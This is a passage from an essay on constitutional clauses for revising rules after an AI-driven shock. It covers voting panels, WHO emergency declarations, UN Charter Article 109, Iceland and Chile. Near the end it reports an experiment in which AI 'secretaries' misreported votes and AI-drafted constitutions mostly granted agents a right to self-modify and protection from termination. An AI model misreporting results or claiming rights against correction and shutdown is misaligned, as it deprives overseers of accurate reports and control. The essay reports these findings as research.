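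In a symposium in the online journal Cato Unbound, the law professor Tom Ginsburg argued that matching the difficulty of amendment to the amount of change needed is probably hopeless, even in a world of fast-changing technology. That is a fair warning against precise numbers, but drafters still set a level of difficulty when they choose a voting rule, even if they don't calculate it.

### A panel of nine

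In this example, a panel of nine experts votes once a year. Each member votes yes with probability 0.7 if the shock is real and 0.2 if it is not, and their errors are independent. The chance of exactly k yes votes is C(9, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)⁹⁻ᵏ, where q is 0.7 or 0.2 and C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. Adding the chances for five or more yes votes, or for six or more, gives the first two rows of this table. The other rows change the assumptions.

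| Rule | Real shocks caught at one vote | False alarms per vote | At least one false alarm in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five votes | 90% | 2% | 18% |
| Six votes | 73% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Five votes, members sometimes err together | 85% | 6% | 49% |
| Six votes, members sometimes err together | 72% | 5% | 42% |
| Five votes, then a government veto | 54% | 1% | 11% |

The last column assumes that no real shock occurs in the ten years. If each vote has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of opening the constitution needlessly at least once in ten votes is nearly one in five.

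The right number of votes also depends on F and M. Suppose the chance that a shock has happened is 1 per cent before anyone votes. Exactly five yes votes raise it to about 9 per cent, six to just under 50 per cent, and seven to 90 per cent. A drafter with a 5 per cent threshold should therefore accept five votes, while one with a 50 per cent threshold should require seven. If seven votes are required, the panel would miss more than half of real shocks at the first vote.

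The next annual vote could catch some of the missed shocks, since a real shock does not go away. But at the pace METR measured in November 2026, AI time horizons would grow about tenfold during that year's delay. Voting every month would shorten the delay but create 120 chances for a false alarm in a decade instead of ten. If each month's vote were independent of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise to 91 per cent with a threshold of five votes and 31 per cent with a threshold of six. These figures are too high because the same people would not vote independently every month, but monthly voting would still raise the risk.

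The least realistic assumption is that the members judge independently. Experts read the same reports and often trained in the same places. In November 2026, a group of forecasters all brought their estimates forward within days of one METR assessment. Suppose that in a quarter of votes all nine members rely on one document and vote as a bloc, with the error rates of a single member. The chance of a false alarm in ten years then rises from 18 to 49 per cent under the five-vote rule. Requiring a sixth vote reduces it only to 42 per cent, because a larger majority doesn't help when all nine members make the same mistake. Drafters would gain more by choosing members who use different evidence, such as economists and security officials as well as AI researchers.

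If the government can veto the panel's findings and approves 60 per cent of them regardless of whether they are correct, the veto reduces real and false alarms by the same proportion. A five-vote panel with such a veto catches 54 per cent of real shocks and has an 11 per cent chance of a false alarm in ten years. A six-vote panel without the veto does better on both counts. A veto is useful only if the government knows something the panel doesn't, or if it is likely to notice when the whole panel has made the same mistake. A government that stands to gain from the revision would approve false findings more readily than this model assumes.

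### The World Health Organization's alarms

The error rates of real panels aren't known, but the World Health Organization (WHO) has a long public record of alarms raised with expert advice. Under the International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", normally after consulting the affected countries and an emergency committee of experts. A declaration leads to temporary recommendations and attracts money and attention. It doesn't make any rule easier to change, so a false alarm does much less harm than it would under a revision clause. WHO also gets regular practice, as it had declared seven emergencies by January 2023, according to *Which Virus Will Cause the Next Pandemic?*, or about one every two years.

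WHO made the first declaration on 25 April 2009, over a new strain of influenza called H1N1 (*Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*). In June it also declared a pandemic, a separate step that depended on how far the virus had spread, not on how ill it made people. The illness turned out milder than officials had feared. A year later the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE, 2010) complained of a "waste of large sums of public money" and said WHO had "vastly overrated" the danger.

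An outside review committee was kinder in 2011, rejecting the charge that WHO had overstated the threat, according to CIDRAP News' *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* (2011). But it called the definition of a pandemic "needlessly complex" and criticised WHO for keeping the names of its expert advisers secret, Cheng reported in *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed* (2011). The committee's full report, in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), describes a belief common among health officials that under uncertainty "it is better to err on the side of safety". The parliamentarians and the health officials disagreed more about F and M than about the virus, since the parliamentarians were considering the harm done by the alarm and the officials were considering the deaths that a worse virus might have caused.

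Calling 2009 a false alarm is also a little unfair, because the virus was new and did spread around the world. WHO's experts recognised the event correctly, and the dispute was over how much it mattered. An AI panel might, for example, likewise find correctly that AI had doubled the pace of research when nothing in the constitution needed changing.

In 2014 WHO was too slow. It declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa on 8 August, almost five months after the outbreak had taken hold, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). More than 11,000 people died. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) found "significant and unjustifiable delays". Experienced WHO staff had sent warnings from the field, which either did not reach senior leaders or did not convince them. The panel traced the late declaration to many causes, including:

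- unreliable data, and groups that would not share what they had
- reluctance to challenge the governments concerned
- worry about the economic damage to the affected countries
- the criticism WHO had received for declaring an emergency in 2009

The third worry was justified. More than 40 countries went beyond WHO's advice and imposed measures that significantly interfered with travel and trade, so a country that reported its cases honestly could expect to lose both. The panel wanted sanctions against countries that imposed such measures, but states were unlikely to support them, according to Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015).

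The delay was shorter for COVID-19. WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its emergency committee had 15 members, according to one of them (Jee, 2020, *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*). They met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree on whether to recommend declaring an emergency. They met again on 30 January and recommended it, and the director-general declared one that day. By then there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the committee's indecision delayed the declaration by eight days.

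Governments themselves then lost far more time. The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month", in which most countries waited because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting. Many moved only after 11 March, when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, although that term has no meaning in the regulations and the January declaration was already the highest alert available. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired the panel, said that with an earlier declaration "we might still have ended up in the same place", according to *World could have prevented COVID-19 catastrophe*. Supporters of an exceptional clause expect a declaration to make politicians act, but the January declaration mostly failed to do so.

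In 2015 the Ebola panel proposed an intermediate alert, because WHO could only declare a full emergency or nothing. WHO replied that its member states could discuss the idea. In June 2024 they agreed on a new level, the "pandemic emergency", as the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* explains, and it took effect in September 2025. But they placed it above the existing emergency, not below it as the panel had proposed. The new level might help with the confusion of 2020, when people waited for a stronger word, but it doesn't make a first alarm easier to raise, which was the difficulty in 2014.

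WHO used the new system in May 2026, when a rare species of Ebola virus appeared in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. A laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May, WHO's African office reported, and the director-general declared an emergency on 17 May. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported eight confirmed cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province at the centre of the outbreak, and stated that the event did not qualify as a pandemic emergency. This was the first time a director-general had declared an emergency before convening the expert committee, according to WHO (2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed that the event was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency. Although the declaration came two days after the laboratory identified the virus, the director-general admitted that the virus had been spreading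 for some time before anyone detected it.

In *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?*, Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026) compare this with a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship the same month, which killed three of 11 patients and led to no declaration. They attribute the difference mainly to how easily each disease spreads, but add that the West African epidemic gave WHO strong incentives to act early on Ebola.

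A recognising body that has just been criticised for one kind of mistake will probably lean towards the other. The Ebola panel's list supports the view that criticism for haste in 2009 led to delay in 2014. It is less clear that criticism for delay led to haste in 2026, because during another Ebola outbreak in Congo the committee declined three times to recommend a declaration before doing so in July 2019, even though the memory of West Africa was fresh. A panel on AI would also work under much heavier political pressure than WHO did in 2009.

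### Provisions that nobody uses

The United Nations Charter once contained something close to an exceptional revision clause, triggered by a date. Under Article 109, calling a conference to review the Charter normally takes two-thirds of the General Assembly and a set number of Security Council members. But if no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the proposal would automatically go on that session's agenda, and a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven of the Council's eleven members could approve it.

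The Assembly used the easier rule to decide that a conference should be held at an appropriate time. The Council agreed on 16 December 1955 by nine votes to one with one abstention (UN Security Council, *Security Council resolution 110 (1955)*, 1955), but the conference has never been held.

The US State Department's confidential *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, from that year, helps to explain why a decision without a date suited almost everybody. Most governments outside the Soviet bloc were unenthusiastic about a conference but reluctant to oppose one openly. Many blamed the organisation's weaknesses more on its members' policies than on the Charter, and expected the Soviet Union to refuse any important change. Some feared that a conference would increase international tension. The United States wanted one, but not in 1956, an election year.

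Kenny, writing in *Reviving the UN Charter After 80 Years* for a coalition campaigning for a Charter review conference, complains that governments have used "this is not the right time" as an excuse since 1955. Brazil, India and South Africa have called for a review. The founders made the conference easier to call but did not make its results easier to adopt. Two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, would have to ratify any changes. Kenny cites this requirement to answer the fear of a worse Charter, but it also gives countries a reason not to bother with a conference, since one that dislikes the veto can expect the permanent members to keep it.

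The harm from never holding the UN Charter review conference is hard to judge. Members have amended the Charter by the ordinary procedure, for example to enlarge the Security Council in 1965. That amendment succeeded because the permanent members accepted it, and any amendment proposed by a conference would have needed their acceptance too.

The states' power to make Congress call a constitutional convention has gone unused for even longer. In Cato Unbound's *America's Unamendable Constitution*, Albert notes that the states have come close to the required two-thirds without reaching it since 1789. Their requests for a convention on a balanced budget reached 32 in 1983, two short of the threshold. State legislators who like a proposed amendment may still fear a convention because nobody knows whether it could be confined to one subject. Albert mentions that the Philadelphia Convention of 1787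 met to revise the Articles of Confederation and wrote a new constitution instead.

An unused amendment procedure can still put pressure on the people who control the ordinary one. Before Congress proposed the direct election of senators in 1912, many states had asked for a convention on the subject, and the prospect of one probably helped persuade the Senate. But if all the official procedures stay blocked, people start to look for unofficial ones. Albert suggests that the president could send amendments directly to state conventions, although Article V gives the president no such role. He concedes that on one reading this would break the Constitution's rules. A clause that nobody can invoke may therefore encourage the sort of improvisation its drafters wanted to prevent.

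The closest example from AI is a promise that one company, OpenAI, made in its 2018 charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical condition for doing this would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

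OpenAI has never publicly invoked this promise to step aside. Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the company's new principles, published on 26 April 2026, do not mention it. In them, OpenAI promises to be open about future changes and observes that it is now a much larger force in the world. The 2018 charter stayed on its website, so it is unclear whether the promise still holds.

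The condition could not have worked without goodwill. OpenAI would have had to decide that a rival was both well-intentioned and ahead, and to estimate the rival's chance of success from outside. By late 2026 one could argue that Anthropic met the test, but OpenAI's executives could argue just as reasonably that it didn't. OpenAI at least stood to gain from invoking the AGI clause in its Microsoft contract, whereas keeping this promise would have meant giving up its business.

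### Why nobody goes first

The benefits of invoking a clause are usually spread across everyone, while the burden falls on whoever invokes it. A state legislature that asks for a convention gains little until 33 others do the same, and it has to answer to its own voters in the meantime. If a society thinks missing a real shock is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm, its decision threshold is a 5 per cent chance that the shock is real. But an official takes the blame for a false alarm alone, while she shares the blame for a missed shock with everyone else who missed it. If a false alarm would hurt her career twice as much as a missed shock, her personal threshold is 67 per cent.

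Vague conditions make delay easier to defend, because nobody can prove that the time is appropriate or that a project is "value-aligned". Exact conditions would help, but the people whom the clause threatens could then dispute the measurement, as they could with METR's changing task sets.

Invoking a clause also tends to look like an accusation. In 2014 some West African authorities denied the extent of the Ebola outbreak, and WHO staff were reluctant to contradict them. A finding that one country was about to dominate the world through AI would be a far more serious accusation, and that country might well employ some of the panel's members.

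These difficulties are worst for clauses that were easy to adopt. A commenter on the Forethought note suggested that some governments might make larger concessions in MacAskill's plan because they expected never to have to honour them. A country that doesn't believe in an intelligence explosion loses nothing by promising to pause for one, so easy agreement beforehand is weak evidence that governments will keep the promise.

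### Remedies and their side effects

**Graded triggers** reduce missed alarms by making the first step less frightening. Four votes on the nine-member panel could start a drafting committee and give experts access to company records, while six would open the revision route. If members err independently, the lower step catches 97 per cent of real shocks. It also has a 59 per cent chance of at least one false alert in ten years, which seems acceptable when the result is an unnecessary committee. But the panel may stop at the lower step to avoid a fight, and so fail to open the revision route when it is needed. WHO's experience in early 2020 also suggests that people may ignore any alert that isn't the highest.

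**An automatic start with a vote to stop** means that nobody has to go first. The route would open when a stated condition was met, unless the recognising body voted within a month to close it. If all nine members of a panel vote, requiring five yes votes to open the route has the same result as opening it unless five vote no. The results can differ when members abstain, stay away or can't agree on a meeting. If three members abstain, five of the remaining six must vote yes to open the route under the first rule, but five of the six must vote no to keep it closed under the second. Silence under the second rule therefore risks opening the route needlessly rather than failing to open it when it is needed.

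Making only the agenda item automatic, as Article 109 did, achieves little. WHO's declaration of May 2026 is a more encouraging model because the director-general acted first and the experts reviewed the decision two days later. But they agreed with it, so nobody yet knows how easily such a committee would reverse an alarm already made public. A constitutional version would need to prevent any amendment from taking effect before the review was over.

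**A duty to publish reasons for not invoking** the clause should reduce missed alarms, because the panel would have to defend its inaction in public. In its 2026 statement on Ebola, WHO explained why the outbreak was an emergency, and a similar duty would have made OpenAI explain each year why no rival met its condition. The duty may increase false alarms, because the panel will feel pressure to act just after a frightening incident. Developers can also learn from the published reasons which measurements to keep below the threshold. A confidential annex, open to opposition legislators, would limit that problem but make the public explanation less complete.

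**Expiry** has the opposite effect. A false alarm does less lasting damage if the special route closes after a year, or if provisional changes lapse without rising majorities like those Ackerman proposed. If M is 20 times the original F, halving F lowers the decision threshold from about 5 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. A panel could then reasonably invoke the clause on weaker evidence, so false alarms may become more frequent, though each would do less harm. Expiry also increases the risk of a practical miss, in which the panel recognises the shock in time but the route closes before legislators agree on a text.

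The clause itself could also expire, for example after 15 years, unless the legislature renewed it by the ordinary procedure. This would stop a later government from using a forgotten clause for some other purpose. It would also make the clause more likely to be gone when a real shock came, especially if renewal fell when nobody was thinking about AI. But a renewal vote would make legislators state whether they still intend to use the clause, which the UN's members have avoided doing with their own provision since 1955.

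## Whether a revision made under pressure would produce rules that last

Even if a panel invokes an exceptional clause at the right moment, legislators or delegates still have to agree on a text, get it adopted and make it bind the people it is meant to restrain. MacAskill gives his convention one month to agree on the text.

### How long founding texts take

The Philadelphia Convention of 1787 sat for just under four months, and the San Francisco conference that completed the United Nations Charter in 1945 took two. Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009), in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, drew a random sample of 150 from the 806 new constitutions adopted since 1789 and found start and end dates for 148. These took 16 months on average, with a standard deviation of 22 months and a median of 10 months. A few very long processes raise the average. Myanmar's 2008 constitution,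 too recent for the sample, took 17 years.

Ginsburg and colleagues measured the time from the first official step, usually an announcement or the election of a drafting body, to the constitution's promulgation. MacAskill's month covers only the negotiation, so the table lists the two periods separately.

| Text | Main drafting | Whole process |
|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | just under 4 months | 16 months, from Congress's call to the ninth state's ratification |
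| UN Charter | 2 months | 14 months, from the first joint drafting talks to entry into force |
| Japan's 1946 constitution | a little over a week | 8 months |
| Median of the 148 constitutions | not measured | 10 months |
| MacAskill's treaties | 1 month | not specified |

Very fast constitution-making seems to be most common in dictatorships, though Ginsburg and colleagues call the evidence for this anecdotal. In February 1938 Romania's king replaced the constitution in 15 days, with a referendum held by oral voting under a state of siege. A few American officials wrote the basic draft of Japan's constitution while the country was under occupation.

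MacAskill can reply that most of the drafting would happen before his convention met, as it did before San Francisco. American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials wrote most of the Charter in the autumn of 1944, and Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the veto in February 1945. But the 50 countries at San Francisco still needed two months to finish a single treaty, and MacAskill's agenda has about a dozen subjects. A month might be enough for treaties that were nearly complete when the delegates arrived. It would probably be too short for the problems nobody has thought of yet, which are one of his main reasons for holding a single convention.

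Early drafting also gives the drafters more influence. Ginsburg and colleagues expect the people involved in the first stages to have a disproportionate say, because later participants tend to work from the existing text. At San Francisco many smaller countries disliked the veto but could not remove it. Delegates to MacAskill's convention might likewise spend the month making small changes to drafts by American officials and think tanks.

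The month also doesn't include time for ratification. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate approved the UN Charter within five weeks of its signature, but the Kigali amendment to the Montreal Protocol took 26 months to come into force. Under MacAskill's plan, AI development could therefore resume long before the treaties bound anybody. States could shorten the gap by agreeing to apply the treaties provisionally, as they did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. MacAskill doesn't mention provisional application in his note, and adding it would be an easy improvement.

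### Writing rules in a crisis

The political theorist Jon Elster, who popularised the Ulysses comparison, thinks the conditions that produce new constitutions are bad for writing them. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), he observes that people almost always write constitutions after a crisis, such as a war, a revolution or the collapse of a regime. A constitution ought to come from calm and impartial argument, but the demand for one arises when people are frightened or angry. Without a crisis, he adds, they may never agree, because nothing forces them to settle.

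Elster's claim that constitutions are "almost always" written after a crisis is too strong. He was writing about Europe and North America, while Ginsburg and colleagues report that about half of new constitutions worldwide came within three years after a war, coup, economic crisis or similar upheaval. Some of those would have done so by chance. Elster gave Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992 as examples of countries that could not agree without a crisis, but Poland adopted a new constitution in 1997, two years after his essay.

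His account of how pressure distorts constitution-making is more persuasive. In Paris in 1789, radicals circulated the names of deputies who voted against them, and some deputies voted against their own convictions out of fear. At Philadelphia, Gouverneur Morris warned the small states that if persuasion did not unite the country, the sword would. MacAskill's convention would also depend on threats, since he wants it to meet while other countries' threats still carry weight. Its treaties would partly reflect who could threaten whom when it met.

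Elster is less pessimistic in the later *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, where he accepts that passion can help as well as harm and quotes Tocqueville's remark that people in danger either rise well above their usual level or sink well below it. Spain wrote its 1978 constitution during a campaign of Basque terrorism, with an army loyal to Franco's memory watching. Its drafters reached broad agreement by trading concessions on the church, the regions and economic policy, and the constitution is still in force. France's 1958 constitution, which de Gaulle obtained under the threat of a military rebellion, is also still in force.

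Elster's 1995 essay recommends a time limit for constitutional assemblies, so that no group can win by stalling. This supports MacAskill's fixed month, but a deadline puts equal pressure on everyone only if failure hurts everyone. If the convention fails, the race resumes with the United States in front. The American delegation could therefore have less to lose than the others by letting time run out, and the others would know it. Extending the pause until the parties agreed on at least a minimal text would remove this advantage, but the United States might refuse such a rule for that reason.

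Elster also suggests that a new constitution should take effect only some time after its adoption, to weaken short-term motives, but he concedes that people in a crisis can rarely wait that long. In *What's in a name?*, the constitutional lawyer Vicki Jackson starts from his paradox and doubts that a country emerging from conflict can produce a lasting constitution "at one blow". Her doubt is a reason to prefer the provisional amendments with rising majorities adapted from Ackerman's scheme.

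### Iceland: a text but no vote

Iceland's three largest banks failed in October 2008, which led to large protests and a demand that ordinary citizens write a new constitution (TheJournal.ie, 2012). In November 2010, voters elected 25 people to write it. The Supreme Court annulled the election because of flaws in how officials had run it, so parliament appointed almost the same people to a council instead. The council unanimously approved its draft in July 2011, after about four months of work.

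In an advisory referendum on 20 October 2012, two-thirds of voters agreed that the draft should be the basis of a new constitution. Turnout was about 49 per cent. The government had wanted to hold the referendum alongside the presidential election in June, which would have raised turnout, but opposition parties blocked this with a filibuster, according to openDemocracy.

In March 2013, 32 of the 63 members of parliament said publicly that they supported the bill, but the parliament's president never put it to a vote (Verfassungsblog, 2013). The parties that had opposed the bill came to power after an election in April. Even if the bill had passed in March, the new parliament would have had to approve it again.

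The outgoing parliament agreed on a temporary amendment procedure that required approval by two-thirds of parliament and 40 per cent of the whole electorate. If two-thirds of voters say yes, a turnout of 60 per cent is enough. The minimum of 80 per cent that Verfassungsblog gives is correct only if the vote is almost evenly split. The 2012 draft would have failed under this procedure, because about a third of the electorate supported it.

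Thorvaldur Gylfason, an economist who sat on the drafting council, argues in *Chain of Legitimacy* that a parliament undermines its own legitimacy when it ignores a constitutional referendum, even an advisory one. He has a stake in the bill, and members of parliament who opposed it could reply that most of the electorate had not voted for it. Either way, the crisis lasted long enough to produce a text but had faded before politicians had to adopt it. That loss of pressure, rather than slow drafting, caused Iceland's trouble.

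### Chile: two texts and two refusals

Chile held votes at every stage, but voters rejected the proposed constitutions. Violent protests began in October 2019 over inequality and living costs, and at least 30 people died. On 15 November most of the parties agreed to let voters decide whether to replace the constitution, which dated from the military dictatorship. In October 2020 about 78 per cent said yes, according to DW's *Why Chileans rejected new constitution proposals* (2023).

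In Chile, an elected convention of 155 members spent a year drafting a new constitution. The right had won fewer than a third of the seats, so the majority did not need its consent. On 4 September 2022, 61.8 per cent of voters rejected the draft. *Chile's Failed Constitution* (2023) attributes the rejection largely to a radical text and the convention's amateurish conduct. Hannig Núñez (2023), in *What Chile's Failed New Constitution Can Teach Us about Democratic Processes*, adds poor communication and disappointed expectations. According to GIGA (2022), a German research institute, most of those who voted no still wanted a new constitution.

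Congress designed the second attempt to avoid the faults of the first. It appointed a commission of experts to write a preliminary draft for an elected council to revise. But right-wing parties won about two-thirds of the council's seats in May 2023, so this time they could ignore the left. International IDEA's *Chile* (2023) records that 55 per cent of voters rejected the council's text on 17 December, with a turnout of 84.5 per cent. Critics had objected to its provisions on women's rights and religion. President Gabriel Boric said the process was closed for the rest of his term.

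Undurraga (2023), in *The Chilean Constitutional Process*, believes that the experts' draft had brought consensus within reach. She chaired the commission, so her view is not neutral, and voters never voted on that draft. But both elected bodies had the same defect, because each reflected the public mood when it was elected and used its majority to write a text that would need support later, when that mood might have changed.

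Couso (2024) asks whether a ratifying referendum is a suitable way to conclude constitution-making, given Chile's two failures. The referendums seem to have been useful, because without them Chile would have adopted a constitution that more than 60 per cent of voters opposed. An exceptional clause that saved time by dropping the referendum would remove this protection when the drafters were most likely to have misjudged the public.

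Chile did amend its constitution by the ordinary route in these years. Besides passing the neurorights amendment of 2021, Congress lowered the majority needed for amendments from as much as two-thirds to four-sevenths in both houses. The shock therefore made later amendments easier, even though it did not produce a new constitution. Neither Chile nor Iceland faced a technological shock, and two failures are too few to show how often such attempts fail. But both countries had a crisis and strong public demand, which supporters of an exceptional clause hope a declaration would create.

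Broad participation may also matter. The political scientists Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi studied 138 new constitutions adopted between 1974 and 2011. The level of democracy later rose in 62 countries and fell or stayed the same in 70. Countries tended to become more democratic where more people took part in making the constitution, especially at the drafting stage. This is a correlation, and governments that invite participation may have been more democratic to begin with. The finding is still some evidence against a plan in which specialists do most of the drafting beforehand.

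### Keeping a convention to its subject

Americans have argued for decades about whether anyone could stop a constitutional convention from exceeding its mandate. Congress had asked the Philadelphia delegates to revise the Articles of Confederation. The delegates replaced the Articles instead, and required the consent of only nine states, although the Articles required the consent of all 13.

Warren Burger, a former chief justice, wrote in 1988 that there was no effective way to limit or muzzle a convention. Scholars disagree about whether the states can confine a convention to one subject in advance. Walter Dellinger argued in 1979 that they could not, while William Van Alstyne argued that they could. In 1971 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to set rules for conventions, but it never became law.

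People who want a convention reply that 38 states would still have to ratify whatever it proposed. This is a strong answer under Article V. The delegates of 1787 were able to change the ratification rule because the existing government was weak and most states went along with them. A modern convention that tried this would face courts and officials with strong reasons to apply the current rule. An exceptional clause would weaken this protection if it lowered the threshold for ratification as well as for drafting.

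A convention is difficult to limit because somebody outside it has to enforce the limit. Elster observes that constituent assemblies "believe themselves to be omnipotent once they come into being", since they claim to create the authority to which everyone else answers. Venezuela's 1999 assembly acted on that belief when it dismissed judges.

South Africa shows that limits on the drafters of a constitution can work. In 1993 its negotiators agreed on 34 principles for a permanent constitution. An elected assembly would write the text, and a new Constitutional Court would check it against the principles. In September 1996 the court refused to certify the assembly's text, but it approved a revised version in December. The main parties had accepted both the principles and the court before anyone knew what the text would contain, and neither side wanted the transition to collapse.

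Drafters of an exceptional clause could copy this arrangement for amendments on a short list of subjects. It would work less well for a paradigm-level shock, because nobody could be sure which subjects belonged on the list. MacAskill wants his convention to be able to take up unforeseen problems, and a court would struggle to enforce limits on a mandate that open. A partial solution is to leave the subjects open but list a few things that delegates may not change, such as elections and the courts.

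### Binding a party that AI has made dominant

Even a well-written treaty may fail if the strongest party no longer has to obey it. In the Forethought note, MacAskill himself raises the objection that the United States might soon have all the power, so the agreements would have no "teeth". He replies that the United States may choose to follow the agreements even if nobody can force it to, and that the agreements could include guarantees, such as a requirement that further AI development take place through an international collaboration.

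He answers a related objection, that the League of Nations and the United Nations proved weak, by pointing to more specific treaties that have done better, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the agreement that created the World Trade Organization. They offer mixed support on this question. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, years late, even though no one could force it to. But the nuclear powers that promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue disarmament still have their weapons 56 years after it came into force. The United States also blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until the body could no longer hear cases.

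Powerful states seem to keep promises that demand little of them and neglect those that would take away their advantage. A treaty limiting the use of superintelligent AI would be the second kind. MacAskill argues that the loss would be small compared with the enormous gains in wealth. That may be true of money, but it is less true of power, because a government that shares control of the world's strongest military gives up some of its own control.

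His second reply is better because it doesn't depend on goodwill. If several countries ran the leading AI project together, no single government would have a separate project it could use to break the agreement. The project's location matters a great deal, though, because if the computers and model weights were all in the United States, an American president could expel the foreign staff and carry on. MacAskill also thinks his plan is compatible with keeping the supply chain for advanced AI spread across countries. For now that looks like the more dependable guarantee, because making the best chips still requires Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, but it would weaken as AI helped the leading country build its own.

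Weaker countries also have to keep their promises during the pause, which gives them an extra month to try to steal model weights. MacAskill expects them to gain more by joining the convention than by stealing. But that is only true if they believe the treaties will still bind the United States afterwards, so doubts about future American compliance would encourage them to steal the weights during the pause.

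Constitutions face a similar problem inside a country. Ginsburg and colleagues describe a theory that a constitution restrains a government by defining what counts as a violation, so that citizens know when to resist together. Resistance works because rulers need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A ruler with automated soldiers and officials would need them much less, so even the clearest text would do little to restrain that ruler. A company that became stronger than its own government would create the same difficulty, since treaties apply to companies through national law.

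The rules on who controls automated forces have to be in place before anyone has such forces, because waiting for a declaration could use up the time when the rules could still be enforced.

### What AI could speed up

MacAskill hopes that AI will make deliberation much more efficient by the time the convention meets. Richard Albert, who wrote the essay on amending the US Constitution, and his fellow legal scholar Kevin Frazier argue that AI can already write a constitution for any country, but that the many steps of constitution-making need different amounts of popular participation. They would let AI assist with some steps and even carry out some on its own. This division is sensible, since translating a draft needs less public consent than choosing between a president and a prime minister.

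*Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. AI models from six developers wrote constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, a single model played a neutral secretary and five debaters with different outlooks, such as a libertarian and a communitarian. Half the sessions added an authoritarian called the Hegemon, and half allowed humans into the imagined world. The debaters proposed articles separately, commented on one another's proposals and gave final arguments. The secretary then wrote a draft, and the debaters voted on it line by line. The sessions produced 627 clauses.

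The drafts shared a core that included due process and freedom from arbitrary termination. Beyond this, the emphasis varied by model. Half of one model's clauses concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12 per cent of another's. At a real convention, the choice of AI adviser could therefore influence the agenda, and delegates might negotiate over which models to use.

Most of the new ideas combined familiar legal concepts with technical vocabulary, and the agents often failed to work out the consequences. Of 86 clauses on ending an agent's existence, only 18 specified who could do it. Another 27 clauses required something like due process but named no judge. Of 49 clauses on agents modifying themselves, 41 made it a right, and the agents never distinguished ordinary learning from an agent rewriting its own goals. Of the four subjects that Ricaud and Galushko examined closely,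 self-modification was the furthest from existing constitutions and received some of the least detailed treatment. A paradigm-level shock would raise subjects of this kind.

The debates also had faults. In two of the model families, the Hegemon agreed with everything. The debater who always spoke first supplied 36 per cent of the traceable clauses, compared with about 15 per cent for each of the other regular debaters. Secretaries also misreported some votes.

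Ricaud and Galushko's conclusion that AI's legal creativity has a ceiling goes beyond their evidence. They ran the sessions in April 2026 with fairly small or cheap models, well behind the best available, and told the secretary to compress everything into two to four articles. They acknowledge that this format may have left little room for judges and remedies. A stronger model with more space might well have included them.

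But better drafting would save less time than MacAskill hopes. Japan's American drafters needed little more than a week without AI, and Iceland's council needed four months. Getting other people to agree took longer. AI could help more with consultation. Brazilians sent 64,000 proposals to the assembly that wrote their 1988 constitution, according to Ginsburg and colleagues, and a model could now sort that many in a day and show delegates where opinions conflicted.

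The experiment could not test whether people would accept the result, because no humans took part in the debates or had to live under the drafts. Ricaud and Galushko say that AI agents have no democratic mandate. Even human participation does not reliably produce support. Ginsburg and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Devra Moehler on Uganda's highly participatory process, which found that citizens who had taken part were no more likely than others to support the constitution, and that the opinions of local leaders mattered more. An AI summary of everyone's views might help delegates write a better text, but they would still have to persuade people to accept it, and one month leaves very little time for that.
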